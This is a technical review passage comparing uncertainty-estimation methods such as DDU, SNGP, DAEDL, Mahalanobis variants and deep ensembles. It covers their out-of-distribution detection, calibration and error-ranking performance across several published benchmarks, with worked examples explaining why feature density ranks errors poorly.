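Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) provide the best evidence on error ranking. In *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, they reran Density-Softmax on language tasks. In one experiment, they trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then tested it on other film reviews and on restaurant reviews. They also tested Density Aware Calibration, a 2023 method by Tomani and colleagues that divides the logits by a temperature. The temperature depends on the distance from an input's features to the nearest training examples, measured in several layers. Held-out data determine how much weight each layer's distance gets. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

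| Method | Film reviews, ECE | Restaurant reviews, ECE | Film reviews, error-ranking AUROC | Restaurant reviews, error-ranking AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4.42 | 4.69 | 98.35 | 98.15 |
| SNGP | 4.18 | 4.89 | 98.53 | 98.10 |
| Density-Softmax | 4.23 | 4.99 | 98.34 | 98.09 |
| Density Aware Calibration | 1.51 | 2.35 | 98.36 | 97.86 |

Density-Softmax was no better than plain softmax at either task. Density Aware Calibration cut the calibration error by half or more, probably because it learns from data how strongly distance should lower confidence, but it did not improve error ranking. The pattern was similar for classifying whether one sentence follows from another. After a change of dataset, the calibration error was 9.77 percent for softmax, 10.09 for Density-Softmax and 2.27 for Density Aware Calibration, while all three had an error-ranking AUROC of about 96.

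These results don't refute Bui and Liu's. The language model was already very good at ranking its errors, which left little room for improvement, and restaurant reviews are a milder shift than heavy blur. Hashimoto and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which lowers confidence when the nearest training examples have a different label from the predicted one. On restaurant reviews, adding this check lowered average confidence from 0.82 to 0.72 for wrong predictions but only from 0.95 to 0.93 for correct ones, a distinction that distance alone could not make. The AUROC still stayed at about 98.2.

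*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) extends density-based temperatures from classification to 3D object detection, where a normalizing flow worked slightly better than a mixture of Gaussians as the density estimate.

### DAEDL on corrupted images and new classes

Yoon and Kim compared DAEDL mainly with other evidential methods and did not include DDU, SNGP or ensembles. They tested shift detection on CIFAR-10-C. At severity 1, DAEDL had an AUPR of 57.9 percent, compared with 56.4 for plain softmax confidence. Guessing would score about 50, so neither method detected mild corruption much better than chance. At severity 5, DAEDL scored 77.7 and softmax confidence scored 75.0.

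The DAEDL paper tested error ranking only on clean images. DAEDL's AUPR was 99.1 percent, against 98.7 for the best rival. AUPR was computed with correct predictions as the positive class, so a more accurate classifier scores higher even if its ranking is no better. DAEDL was also more accurate than that rival, at 91.1 percent against 89.2, which may explain part of the difference.

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) reran DAEDL in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* and added the ensemble that Yoon and Kim had left out. They too propose a rival method, DIP-EDL. All figures are percentages for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

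| Method and source | Accuracy | CIFAR-100, AUROC | SVHN, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAEDL, Yoon and Kim | 91.1 | 86.0 | 89.2 |
| DAEDL, Carlotti and colleagues | 88.8 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| Deep ensemble, Carlotti and colleagues | 96.1 | 90.7 | 96.3 |
| DIP-EDL, Carlotti and colleagues | 95.0 | 90.0 | 96.6 |

DAEDL did about three points worse than in its developers' tests and was well behind the ensemble on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The networks probably explain much of this. Yoon and Kim used a VGG-16, which has no residual connections, and DAEDL's accuracy in the rerun suggests a similarly weak classifier. On handwritten digits, where the network matters less, the rerun matched the original almost exactly, with an AUROC of 99.9 percent for detecting Japanese characters in both.

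The DIP-EDL results suggest that the problem does not come from the density itself. DIP-EDL also fits Gaussians to features, though it takes them from a Wide ResNet. It uses density only to set the total amount of evidence, and a separately trained classifier divides that evidence among the classes. Removing the classifier left both detection scores unchanged, so they depended on density alone. Density scored within a point of the ensemble on CIFAR-100.

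Carlotti and colleagues also tried a scientific task, classifying the spectra of galaxies and quasars, with stars as the unfamiliar class. DAEDL's accuracy equalled the share of quasars in the data, a sign that it had labelled everything a quasar. A density factor can't change a label, so none could have corrected these errors. DAEDL's AUROC for detecting stars was 57.5 percent, compared with 74.3 percent for the ensemble.

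Some later comparisons with DAEDL reuse earlier results rather than testing the method again. For its experiments on a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) takes the DAEDL figures from a 2025 paper by Yoon and Kim.

### Taking features from an earlier layer

Having to train with spectral normalization is a serious obstacle for anyone who already has a trained network. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) propose leaving the network as it is and looking for an earlier layer where the features have not yet collapsed.

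To choose the layer, they compute two numbers for each one. The first is the share of the total variation in the features that occurs within classes, which approaches zero as the features of each class converge on a single point. The second is the validation accuracy of a simple classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features. They pick the layer with the highest accuracy among those where the share is above 0.2. If the share is very close to 0.2, they combine the layers on either side of the cutoff.

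Suppose a layer outputs a single number, with cats centred on 0 and dogs on 10. If each class has a standard deviation of 1, the variance within classes is 1 and the variance between them is 25, so the within-class share is 1/26, or 0.04, and the layer counts as collapsed. If an earlier layer has the same averages but a standard deviation of 3, the share is 9/34, or 0.26, and the layer qualifies. With normally distributed features, the simple classifier is right about 95 percent of the time on the earlier layer and almost always on the later one. The method therefore uses features that separate the classes less well but still reflect differences within them.

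The features of an early layer can have very many dimensions. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a full covariance matrix would be 131,072 by 131,072. Jimenez and Katzfuss therefore compress the features before fitting DDU's Gaussians. They also train a new linear classifier on the compressed features, with an approximate distribution over its weights, and use it to make the predictions. They keep density separate from the probabilities, as DDU does.

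Their measurements on that ResNet-50 suggest why retraining may be unnecessary. With spectral normalization, the share of variation stayed above 0.2 until the final layer. Without it, the features collapsed earlier, but several layers before the collapse separated the classes about as well as the final layer did. Those earlier layers still contained the information needed to estimate density, which was lost only in the later layers. Using those earlier layers could help in a case like the ImageNet test by Mucsányi and colleagues, which started from a classifier that was already trained.

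However, the share of variation is an indirect measure. It shows that images of the same class still differ from one another, but not that an unfamiliar object would be mapped to a different part of the feature space. An earlier layer may also respond more to brightness or noise, which would lower the density of images the classifier still gets right.

The published experiments don't test either concern. Jimenez and Katzfuss used no corrupted images or near-OOD set, and gave no results for SNGP or ensembles. They compared their method with DDU on a mixture of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the out-of-distribution set. On a ResNet-18, density had an AUROC of 0.99 with spectral normalization, a skip connection or neither, so the test was too easy to distinguish the three. On a VGG-16, the skip connection raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 1.0, which is better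 evidence that an earlier layer can make up for missing residual connections.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the skip connection lowered a Wide ResNet's calibration error from 0.023 to 0.005 and its accuracy by 0.2 points. Ordinary temperature scaling is simpler and achieves much of the same gain. Mukhoti and colleagues reported an error of 0.0085 after applying it to the same architecture. The method's developers reported all the figures for skip connections.

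## 2026: Detecting new classes that resemble the training classes

On CIFAR-10, feature density detects unfamiliar classes about as well as a deep ensemble, but on ImageNet it does worse than plain softmax when the new classes resemble the training classes. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) report both results in *probly*, which presents a software package for uncertainty estimation and uses it to compare more than 20 methods. None of the researchers developed DDU, SNGP or deep ensembles. The difference between the two datasets may help explain why density fails, and work on related detectors suggests that the problem is in DDU's covariance matrices.

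### The probly benchmark

For CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch for 200 passes through the data. CIFAR-100 was the near-OOD set, and the far-OOD sets contained handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and photographs of scenes. For ImageNet, they started with a pretrained ResNet-50 from the torchvision library and trained it for 20 more passes.

The ImageNet tests follow OpenOOD v1.5, a standard benchmark for OOD detection. One near-OOD set, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images from the classes easiest to confuse with the training classes. The other, NINCO, has 5,879 photographs that its makers inspected individually to make sure none showed an object from a training class. The far-OOD sets contain textures and photographs of plants and animals.

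The ensembles had ten members. These are AUROC scores averaged over three runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
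| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

The CIFAR-10 results reproduce the DDU developers' findings that the method nearly matches an ensemble on CIFAR-100 and scores well on far-OOD images. In an earlier test, Postels and colleagues' version of DDU scored only 0.638 on CIFAR-100, but that failure probably came from the implementation, since an outside team can evidently get DDU to work on a small ResNet.

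On ImageNet, DDU goes from 2.7 points above the softmax baseline to 9.6 points below it on near-OOD images. DDU's scores varied by only about 1.2 points between runs, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 24 methods in the ImageNet table, including the baseline, only two did clearly worse. Density still helped a little on far-OOD images, but temperature scaling helped just as much.

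The ensemble gained only 0.6 points over the baseline on the near-OOD sets. As in the 2024 benchmark, all its members started from the same pretrained weights, which probably weakened it. The comparison between DDU and plain softmax, which outperformed DDU, is therefore more informative.

The "near" label is also imprecise. The ensemble scored 0.717 on SSB-hard but 0.849 on NINCO, higher than its score on either far-OOD set. How similar two classes look to a person only roughly predicts how well a network can distinguish them.

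### The effect of the uncertainty score

The credal wrapper in the last row uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble, so its lead comes entirely from how it scores their predictions. Like other credal methods, it represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives, and the set contains every distribution within those limits. The uncertainty score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set.

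Suppose nine members give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while the tenth gives 0.6 and 0.4. The credal score is 0.35, and it would be the same if five members had given 0.6. The mutual information, which Hofman and colleagues use for the deep ensemble, is only 0.03 because it averages over all ten members, and nine of them agree. It would be about 0.06 with an even split. The credal score's sensitivity to a single differing member may help detect unfamiliar images, on which perhaps only one or two members are less confident.

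DDU therefore matches the ensemble on CIFAR-10 when the ensemble is scored by mutual information. With the credal score, the same ten networks are almost two points ahead of DDU on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

Three of the evaluators, Timo Löhr, Paul Hofman and Eyke Hüllermeier, have a stake in credal methods. They helped develop credal relative likelihood, which has the highest near-OOD score on ImageNet, at 0.806. However, the credal wrapper, which a different group developed, does almost as well. The evaluators' stake also has no obvious bearing on how DDU compares with softmax.

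SNGP did worse than the baseline in all four tests. Its score was also mutual information, computed from 100 samples of its last layer, rather than the logit-based score its developers prefer. Mutual information may be a poor way to score SNGP, because it was almost zero on ordinary CIFAR-10 images in the 2024 benchmark.

A separate test measured abstention much as the 2024 benchmark did. On ImageNet, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.928 for DDU, 0.927 for the baseline, 0.935 for the ensemble and 0.892 for SNGP. The package has no combined uncertainty score for DDU, so it uses softmax entropy for this task, which does not involve density. DDU's result therefore shows only that a spectrally normalized network's softmax output is about as useful as an ordinary network's.

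The active-learning tests do include density. On CIFAR-10, choosing which images to label by density gave an average accuracy of 81.4 percent over the rounds of labeling. An ordinary network averaged 79.4 percent with random choices and 81.5 percent when it chose images whose two most likely classes had similar probabilities. On a synthetic tabular dataset with five classes, density reached 69.3 percent, while an ordinary network with random choices reached 87.5 percent. The tests on that dataset used plain fully connected networks, which do not suit DDU, but the result is still a reason not to use density there.

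Hofman and colleagues advise practitioners that DDU is "a sound alternative" to ensembles when efficiency matters. Their CIFAR-10 results support this advice, but their ImageNet results do not support it for new classes that resemble the old ones. An unmodified softmax network detects those classes much better than DDU and uses even less compute.

### Too few images for each covariance matrix

One hypothesis is that the reversal comes from a shortage of training images, which may also have hurt DDU in the 2024 benchmark. There, each class had about 1,300 images for a ResNet-50's 2,048 features. After the class mean is subtracted, 1,300 points can vary in at most 1,299 independent directions. They show no variation in the other 749 or more, so the class's covariance matrix cannot have full rank. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and Hofman and colleagues kept 10 percent of them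 for validation. The remaining 4,500 give almost nine images for each of a ResNet-18's 512 features.

The usual correction is to add a small constant to every variance. A Gaussian penalizes each deviation by its square divided by the variance in that direction, so the penalty in an empty direction depends heavily on the constant. Suppose the true variance in one of these directions is 1 and the constant is 0.0001. An ordinary test image that deviates by 1 should get a penalty of 1 in that direction but gets 10,000. Hundreds of such directions can outweigh those in which the training images did show how the class varies. A large constant makes the density almost insensitive to deviations in the empty directions, including any that would indicate a new class.

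The best evidence comes from Müller and Hein (2025). *Mahalanobis++* tested detectors on 44 already trained ImageNet models without further training. The detectors included a DDU-style score with a separate covariance matrix for each class, and the Mahalanobis distance, whose single shared matrix can be estimated from all 1.28 million training images.

Müller and Hein's own method, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before computing the shared-matrix distance, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). They introduced this step because the lengths vary far more than a Gaussian allows, and on many models short vectors score as familiar under the ordinary distance whatever the image shows. On one model, halving the vectors of unfamiliar images made the detector using the ordinary distance accept all of those images, and doubling the vectors made it reject them all. On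 that model, the ordinary distance also failed 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, such as a plain black square, while Mahalanobis++ failed none.

The table shows false-positive rates for a ResNet-50. Each rate is the percentage of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of ordinary ones. Lower is better, and random guessing would give 95 percent.

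| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.7 | 66.2 |
| Separate matrices, normalized lengths | 91.0 | 88.6 |
| Shared matrix (Mahalanobis) | 75.5 | 32.2 |
| Shared matrix, normalized lengths (Mahalanobis++) | 65.4 | 43.0 |

The second and fourth rows use the same features and normalization, and differ mainly in whether the classes share a matrix. The detector is barely better than guessing with separate matrices but clearly beats softmax with a shared one. The features therefore contained the information needed to detect many of the new classes, but the separate Gaussians failed to use it.

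The 44 models also allow a broader check, because their architectures produce feature vectors of different lengths. If a shortage of images is the problem, separate matrices should do worse as the number of features grows. These are average near-OOD false-positive rates, with the models grouped by their number of features:

| Features | Models | Softmax confidence | Separate matrices | Mahalanobis++ |
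|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 or 384 | 7 | 75.0 | 67.1 | 64.0 |
| 768 | 13 | 66.6 | 62.4 | 53.4 |
| 1,024 | 12 | 58.8 | 58.1 | 45.9 |
| 1,152 to 1,536 | 8 | 60.7 | 68.2 | 47.8 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 76.6 | 87.1 | 62.7 |

Separate matrices beat softmax on all seven of the narrowest models and lose to it on all 12 models with more than 1,024 features. Their gap behind the shared matrix grows from 3 points in the first row to 24 in the last. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, which also shows that DDU-style density can work on ImageNet when a model has few features.

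The groups differ in more than the number of features. For example, all four models in the last row are ResNets, and many of the others were first trained on larger datasets. Comparisons within one family avoid part of this problem. Among ConvNeXt V2 models pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset, going from 1,024 to 1,536 features lowered the false-positive rate of Mahalanobis++ from 34.7 to 31.2 but raised that of separate matrices from 46.1 to 54.9. The DeiT III models with the same kind of pretraining are an exception, because separate matrices improved on softmax by more at 1,024 features than at 384.

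A shortage of images alone also cannot be a sufficient explanation, because DDU beat softmax on CIFAR-100 in its developers' tests even though its matrices lack full rank there too. DDU's performance may depend heavily on how the implementer makes the matrices invertible, which neither Hofman and colleagues nor Müller and Hein mention in their descriptions of the method.

The two studies also got different results on far-OOD images. DDU was slightly better than softmax in the probly benchmark, while separate matrices were much worse than softmax on Müller and Hein's ResNet-50. This may be because the probly version used spectral normalization, because it did not normalize the lengths, or because the studies used different measures.

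### Features that do not help to tell classes apart

Near-OOD detection can fail even when there are plenty of images to estimate the covariance matrix. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. The Mahalanobis distance, with one matrix estimated from the whole training set, had an AUROC of 74.9 percent, compared with 80.1 percent for softmax confidence.

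They found the reason by splitting the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. In the 120 directions where the features varied most, unfamiliar images were clearly further from the training data than ordinary ones. In the rest, the two groups were at similar distances. The distance adds up all the directions, so the many uninformative ones hid the difference.

A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each of 640 independent features has a standard deviation of 1, and a new class differs from a known one by 5 in a single feature. An ordinary image's squared distance from its class mean averages 640, with a standard deviation of about 36. The new class adds 25 to that average, which is less than one standard deviation. With only ten features, the standard deviation would be about 4.5, and the same increase would stand out.

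Ren and colleagues correct for this with the relative Mahalanobis distance. They fit one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the classes, and subtract the distance under it:

relative distance to class k = distance to class k − distance to the whole training set.

In directions unrelated to the classes, both Gaussians have nearly the same center and spread, so their contributions cancel. In directions that separate the classes, the overall Gaussian is much wider and subtracts little. The correction raised the AUROC from 74.9 to 81.0 percent, slightly above softmax. A better density estimate does not necessarily solve the problem, since replacing the Gaussians with normalizing flows gave only 76.1 percent without a similar correction.

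DDU makes no such correction, so uninformative features could hurt it as well. They may be a further problem on ImageNet, besides the shortage of images, because a network with more features can have more uninformative ones. On Müller and Hein's ResNet-50, the relative distance lowered the near-OOD false-positive rate from 75.5 to 64.6 percent, about as much as normalizing the lengths did, but it raised the far-OOD rate from 32.2 to 61.2 percent. None of these scores is best for a user who does not know which kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

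### Pretrained weights as a rival explanation

Another difference between the two probly experiments is that only the CIFAR-10 networks had spectral normalization from the start of training, as in the 2024 benchmark. The results of Charpentier and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining can weaken density-based uncertainty estimates.

The evidence on whether additional training improves detection is mixed. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance for detecting CIFAR-10 rose from 67.2 to 94.4 percent. However, that network had first been trained on other images, whereas Hofman and colleagues continued to train an ImageNet classifier on ImageNet. In an experiment by Ren and colleagues with DNA sequences, longer training on the same data lowered the AUROC from 66.2 percent after 50,000 steps to 53.1 percent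 after 500,000, even though test accuracy rose.

Müller and Hein's results are more direct evidence, because their ResNet-50 appears to have the same torchvision weights that Hofman and colleagues started from. Without further training, separate matrices already did ten points worse than softmax on near-OOD images, so the 20 extra passes are not needed to produce the failure. Since the shared matrix did well on the same features, the original training had not destroyed the necessary information.

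This makes the covariance estimates the more likely cause, but it does not rule out the pretrained weights. Training with spectral normalization from the start might have produced features that a separate Gaussian for each class describes better, even with few images. A simple test would be to fit one shared covariance matrix to the features of the ImageNet networks that Hofman and colleagues trained for DDU. If the near-OOD score rose above that of softmax, the separate matrices would be the cause. Their package includes the Mahalanobis method, but their results tables omit it.

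### A check on brain signals

Density also did badly on a very different kind of data. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that use electrical brain signals to identify which movement a person is making or imagining. Such a classifier can control a device, so it should do nothing when the signal matches none of the movements it was trained on.

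They used three public datasets with 9, 12 and 62 participants and four classes each, such as left hand, right hand, feet and rest. For each participant, they trained a network on three of the classes and tested whether its uncertainty was higher for the fourth, then repeated this with each class left out in turn. An omitted hand movement is a near-OOD class by any standard. The ensembles had five members. The figures are median AUROC scores:

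| Method | BNCI2014 | Schirrmeister2017 | Stieger2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| DUQ | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.472 |
| DDU | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |

DDU and DUQ were close to chance on all three datasets. Averaged over the datasets, they did significantly worse than every other method but did not differ significantly from each other. Most of the gap comes from Stieger2021, the largest dataset. On the other two, softmax was also not far above chance.

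Mulder and colleagues describe DDU's score backwards, with high density indicating an unfamiliar input. If they also computed it that way, correcting the mistake would change DDU's medians only to 0.481, 0.496 and 0.511, still close to chance.

Mulder and colleagues applied spectral normalization to only one layer, so the test is not a fair trial of DDU as its developers designed it. A shortage of data does not obviously explain DDU's poor results, because its lowest median was on Stieger2021, the dataset with the most examples per class (about 340 for training). On that dataset, softmax detected omitted classes more easily for participants whose movements were easier to classify, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but for DDU the correlation was about zero. The nearest-neighbor method, which measures how far an input's normalized features are from those of individual training examples, reached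 0.632 with the same network. As on ImageNet, the features contained information about the new class that one Gaussian per class did not capture.

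## Why detecting a shift does not mean ranking errors

Poor covariance estimates may explain why DDU misses some new classes, but they can't fully explain why density ranks errors badly. Even an exactly correct density can be lower after a harmless change than after a harmful one. A model with two features is enough to show this.

Suppose the features of two equally common classes follow Gaussians centered on (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with a variance of 1 in every direction. The best classifier picks the class with the nearer center, so its boundary is the line where the first feature is 0. It gets 2.3 percent of inputs wrong, which is how often a Gaussian variable falls more than two standard deviations below its mean. Now let a shift move the features of the second class, while the labels and the classifier stay the same:

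| Shift of the second class | New center | Fall in log density at the center | Softmax entropy at the center | Error rate for the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.003 | 2.3% |
| (0, 3) | (2, 3) | 4.5 | 0.003 | 2.3% |
| (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.3 | 0.693 | 50% |

The log of a Gaussian density falls by half the squared distance from the center, so moving the class up by 3 lowers it by 4.5. Moving the class to the midpoint lowers it by only 2, and the other class contributes equal density there, which adds back log 2, or about 0.7. Density therefore falls much more under the harmless shift. The classifier's probability for the second class is 1/(1 + e^(−4x)), where x is the first feature. The other feature doesn't appear in this formula, so the harmless shift leaves entropy unchanged, while the harmful one raises it.

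Suppose a test set has 100 inputs from a harmless shift, with 2 errors, and 100 from a harmful shift, with 50 errors. Density and entropy each separate the two groups but do not rank inputs within them. If density assigns higher uncertainty to the harmless group, its AUROC for ranking errors is 0.19, while entropy's is 0.81 if it assigns higher uncertainty to the harmful group.

The full DDU method would do better than density alone. A threshold that accepts 95 percent of ordinary inputs would accept an input at the midpoint, because about a quarter of ordinary inputs have a lower density. The softmax entropy would then correctly mark it as ambiguous. But the threshold would reject about three quarters of the inputs that moved up, and the classifier labels almost all of those correctly. Density-Softmax and DAEDL would make a similar mistake because they lower confidence where density is low.

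### Fitting features and fitting labels

Mukhoti and colleagues, who developed DDU, describe a related mismatch in Proposition 5.3. They consider using one mixture of Gaussians, q(y, z), both to describe the features z and to predict the class y. The best class probabilities come from maximizing the average of log q(y|z), and the best description of the features comes from maximizing the average of log q(z). They state that a single mixture might not do both. If a mixture with one Gaussian per class does both, it must be the mixture DDU fits, but DDU's mixture doesn't always do both.

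The proof starts from the identity

log q(y, z) = log q(y|z) + log q(z).

DDU fits its Gaussians by maximizing the average of the left side. At that maximum, the slopes of the two averaged terms on the right cancel. Unless both slopes are zero, a small change to the Gaussians that improves the class probabilities makes the description of the features worse, and vice versa.

Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional dataset of three classes, in which 4 percent of the labels are wrong. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

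| What the Gaussians maximize | Labels, −log q(y\|z) | Features, −log q(z) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the labels | 0.179 | 5.300 |
| Fit to labels and features together, as in DDU | 0.217 | 4.758 |
| Fit to the features | not applicable | 4.707 |

DDU's procedure described the features almost as well as possible, but its class probabilities were overconfident for an ambiguous point between the clusters. On CIFAR-10, classifying with the Gaussians barely lowered accuracy, from 95.97 to 95.88 percent, but it raised the calibration error from 2.23 to 4.12 percent. (Both errors are evidently from before temperature scaling.)

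This is a good reason to take the class probabilities from the softmax layer, but it doesn't explain the ranking failure in the two-feature example. The Gaussians there are the true distribution of the training data, so no model could fit the labels and features better. The failure comes from using q(z) to rank errors, since q(z) sums the densities of all the classes and no longer shows which class is more likely.

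### Uncertainty about the weights

Postels and colleagues blamed the fixed weights of single-network methods for their poor error ranking. Their argument is that features vary for two reasons: inputs differ, and training could have ended with different weights. A full account of the features would average over both:

p(z) = ∫ [ ∫ p(z|x, θ) p(x) dx ] q(θ) dθ,

where x is the input, θ stands for the weights, and q(θ) is the distribution of weights that training might produce. A method with fixed weights computes only the part in square brackets, for one value of θ. Postels and colleagues argue that this is enough to detect unusual inputs but understates the uncertainty in the predictions, which makes density a poor guide to errors.

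Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout did well in their experiments, which fits this argument because both methods vary the weights. But softmax entropy also comes from a single network with fixed weights, and it ranked errors better than DDU on corrupted CIFAR images and in the CARLA driving scenes. Fixed weights therefore can't explain why softmax entropy beat density, though they may explain why ensembles beat softmax entropy. In the two-feature example, density gets the order wrong even though the classifier already has the best possible boundary, so there is no uncertainty about its weights to add.

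Postels and colleagues give a more convincing explanation in their conclusion. Features contain information that is irrelevant to whether a prediction is correct, and a method that uses only density leaves out the predicted probabilities, which would help filter that information out. The second feature in the example is this kind of information. Postels and colleagues also note that SNGP, the single-network method that ranked errors best in their tests, computes its uncertainty from its predictions.

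The pattern has exceptions. MIR, which also uses density alone, had a slightly higher AUROC than softmax entropy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (0.790 against 0.782), although it did worse on the other three shifted datasets. Density can therefore be a useful guide to errors when it is lower on the inputs the classifier gets wrong.

### The best score for each task

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction precise by working out which score would be best for each task if everything about the data were known.

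For OOD detection, the best score is the ratio of two input densities:

p_ood(x) / p_id(x),

where p_id is the density of ordinary inputs and p_ood is the density of foreign ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no other score catches more foreign inputs at the same rate of false alarms. The ratio doesn't depend on the labels, the classifier or the cost of a mistake. Feature density estimates only the bottom half of it, and in feature space rather than input space.

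In the two-feature example, the ratio at the center of the moved class is about 180 for the harmless shift and 7.4 for the harmful one. The perfect detector would therefore also flag the harmless shift more strongly, so improving the density estimate or the detector would not fix the ranking.

For abstention, the best score is the expected loss of the model's prediction at the input. Paplhám and colleagues divide this loss into two parts:

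T(x) = A(x) + E(x).

T(x) is the model's expected loss, and A(x) is the expected loss of the best possible prediction, which is above zero if the input is ambiguous. The difference, E(x), is the regret, or the loss a better model could have avoided.

Suppose people would label a picture "cat" 90 percent of the time and "dog" 10 percent, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. Under the log loss, which is the negative log of the probability given to the correct label, the regret is 0.29. Under the 0/1 loss, which counts only whether the predicted class is right, the regret is zero, because the model predicts "cat" and that is the best answer.

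Risk and regret can put images in opposite orders. Paplhám and colleagues give an example with two pictures, scored by the log loss:

| Picture | True chance of "cat" | Model's probability of "cat" | Unavoidable loss A | Regret E | Total T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Clear | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A user should reject the ambiguous picture first if they want to avoid errors of any kind, but the clear picture first if they only want to avoid errors a better model would not have made.

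Their Theorem 1 covers both aims and everything in between. Suppose a user wants to accept as many inputs as possible while keeping the average loss and the average regret of the accepted inputs below chosen limits. The theorem states that the best rule accepts an input exactly when

(1 − λ) × A(x) + λ × E(x) ≤ τ,

for some threshold τ and some weight λ between 1/2 and 1. At λ = 1/2, the rule orders inputs by total expected loss, as in ordinary abstention. At λ = 1, it orders them by regret alone. For the two pictures, the order switches at a λ of about 0.54.

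The proof assigns a multiplier to each limit, a for the loss and b for the regret. In the simplest version of the problem, accepting an input has a value of 1 and a penalty of a × T(x) + b × E(x), so the user should accept it if the penalty is below 1. Since T is A + E, the penalty equals a × A(x) + (a + b) × E(x), and dividing by 2a + b gives the rule in the theorem. The weight on E is never smaller than the weight on A, because regret is part of the total loss and counts towards both limits. The theorem assumes that the average loss and regret are finite and that the combined score has no ties. Ties are common under the 0/1 loss, and the best rule may then have to accept some of the tied inputs at random.

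Density does not appear in the rule. It can help with abstention only if it happens to track A, E or their sum.

Paplhám and colleagues also show how much the tasks can differ, using a simulated problem with one input variable. The true curve oscillates quickly at one end, the noise is large at the other, and the training data has a gap in between. For each task, they marked the 20 percent of inputs that the best score would reject or flag. The set rejected for abstention and the set flagged as out-of-distribution shared at most 1 percent of their inputs.

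### Fourteen methods on images with repeated labels

Measuring regret requires the true probability of each label, which ordinary datasets don't provide. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and treated the share of an image's labels that each class received as the true probability of that class. They compared fourteen methods, using mostly networks that Hofman and colleagues had already trained for the probly benchmark. Paplhám and colleagues did not develop DDU, SNGP or deep ensembles, though two of them had earlier proposed abstaining on the basis of regret.

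For each method, they accepted the least uncertain images first and tracked the average loss or regret of the accepted images as more were added. They scaled the area under the resulting curve so that a perfect order scores 0 and a random order scores 1. Lower is better, unlike for the OOD scores. The table shows results for each method's epistemic uncertainty score (feature density for DDU), with ranks among the fourteen in brackets. The ensemble has five members.

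| Task | DDU | SNGP | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD detection, AUROC | 0.899 (2) | 0.816 (12) | 0.902 (1) |
| Far-OOD detection, AUROC | 0.935 (1) | 0.852 (11) | 0.929 (2) |
| Regret, log loss | 0.438 (5) | 0.370 (3) | 0.478 (8) |
| Regret, 0/1 loss | 0.089 (1) | 0.888 (11) | 0.347 (6) |
| Abstention, log loss | 0.479 (5) | 0.481 (6) | 0.495 (7) |
| Abstention, 0/1 loss | 0.311 (4) | 0.931 (11) | 0.616 (7) |

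Under the log loss, the ensemble was the best near-OOD detector but only eighth at ordering regret, while SNGP was twelfth at detection but third at regret. Across all fourteen methods, the rank correlation between regret and OOD detection was 0.18 for near-OOD sets and 0.04 for far-OOD sets. The regret rankings from two seeds had a correlation of 0.93, so noise between training runs doesn't explain these low correlations.

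Even these low correlations are partly due to one method, NatPN, the successor to PostNet, which came last on both OOD tests and on regret. Without it, the rank correlations for the other thirteen methods are −0.03 and −0.20. With all fourteen methods, the correlations also varied with the choice of loss, from 0.34 and 0.22 under the Brier score to 0.53 and 0.34 under the 0/1 loss. With so few methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The results therefore show that OOD detection is a poor guide to regret, but not that the two are unrelated.

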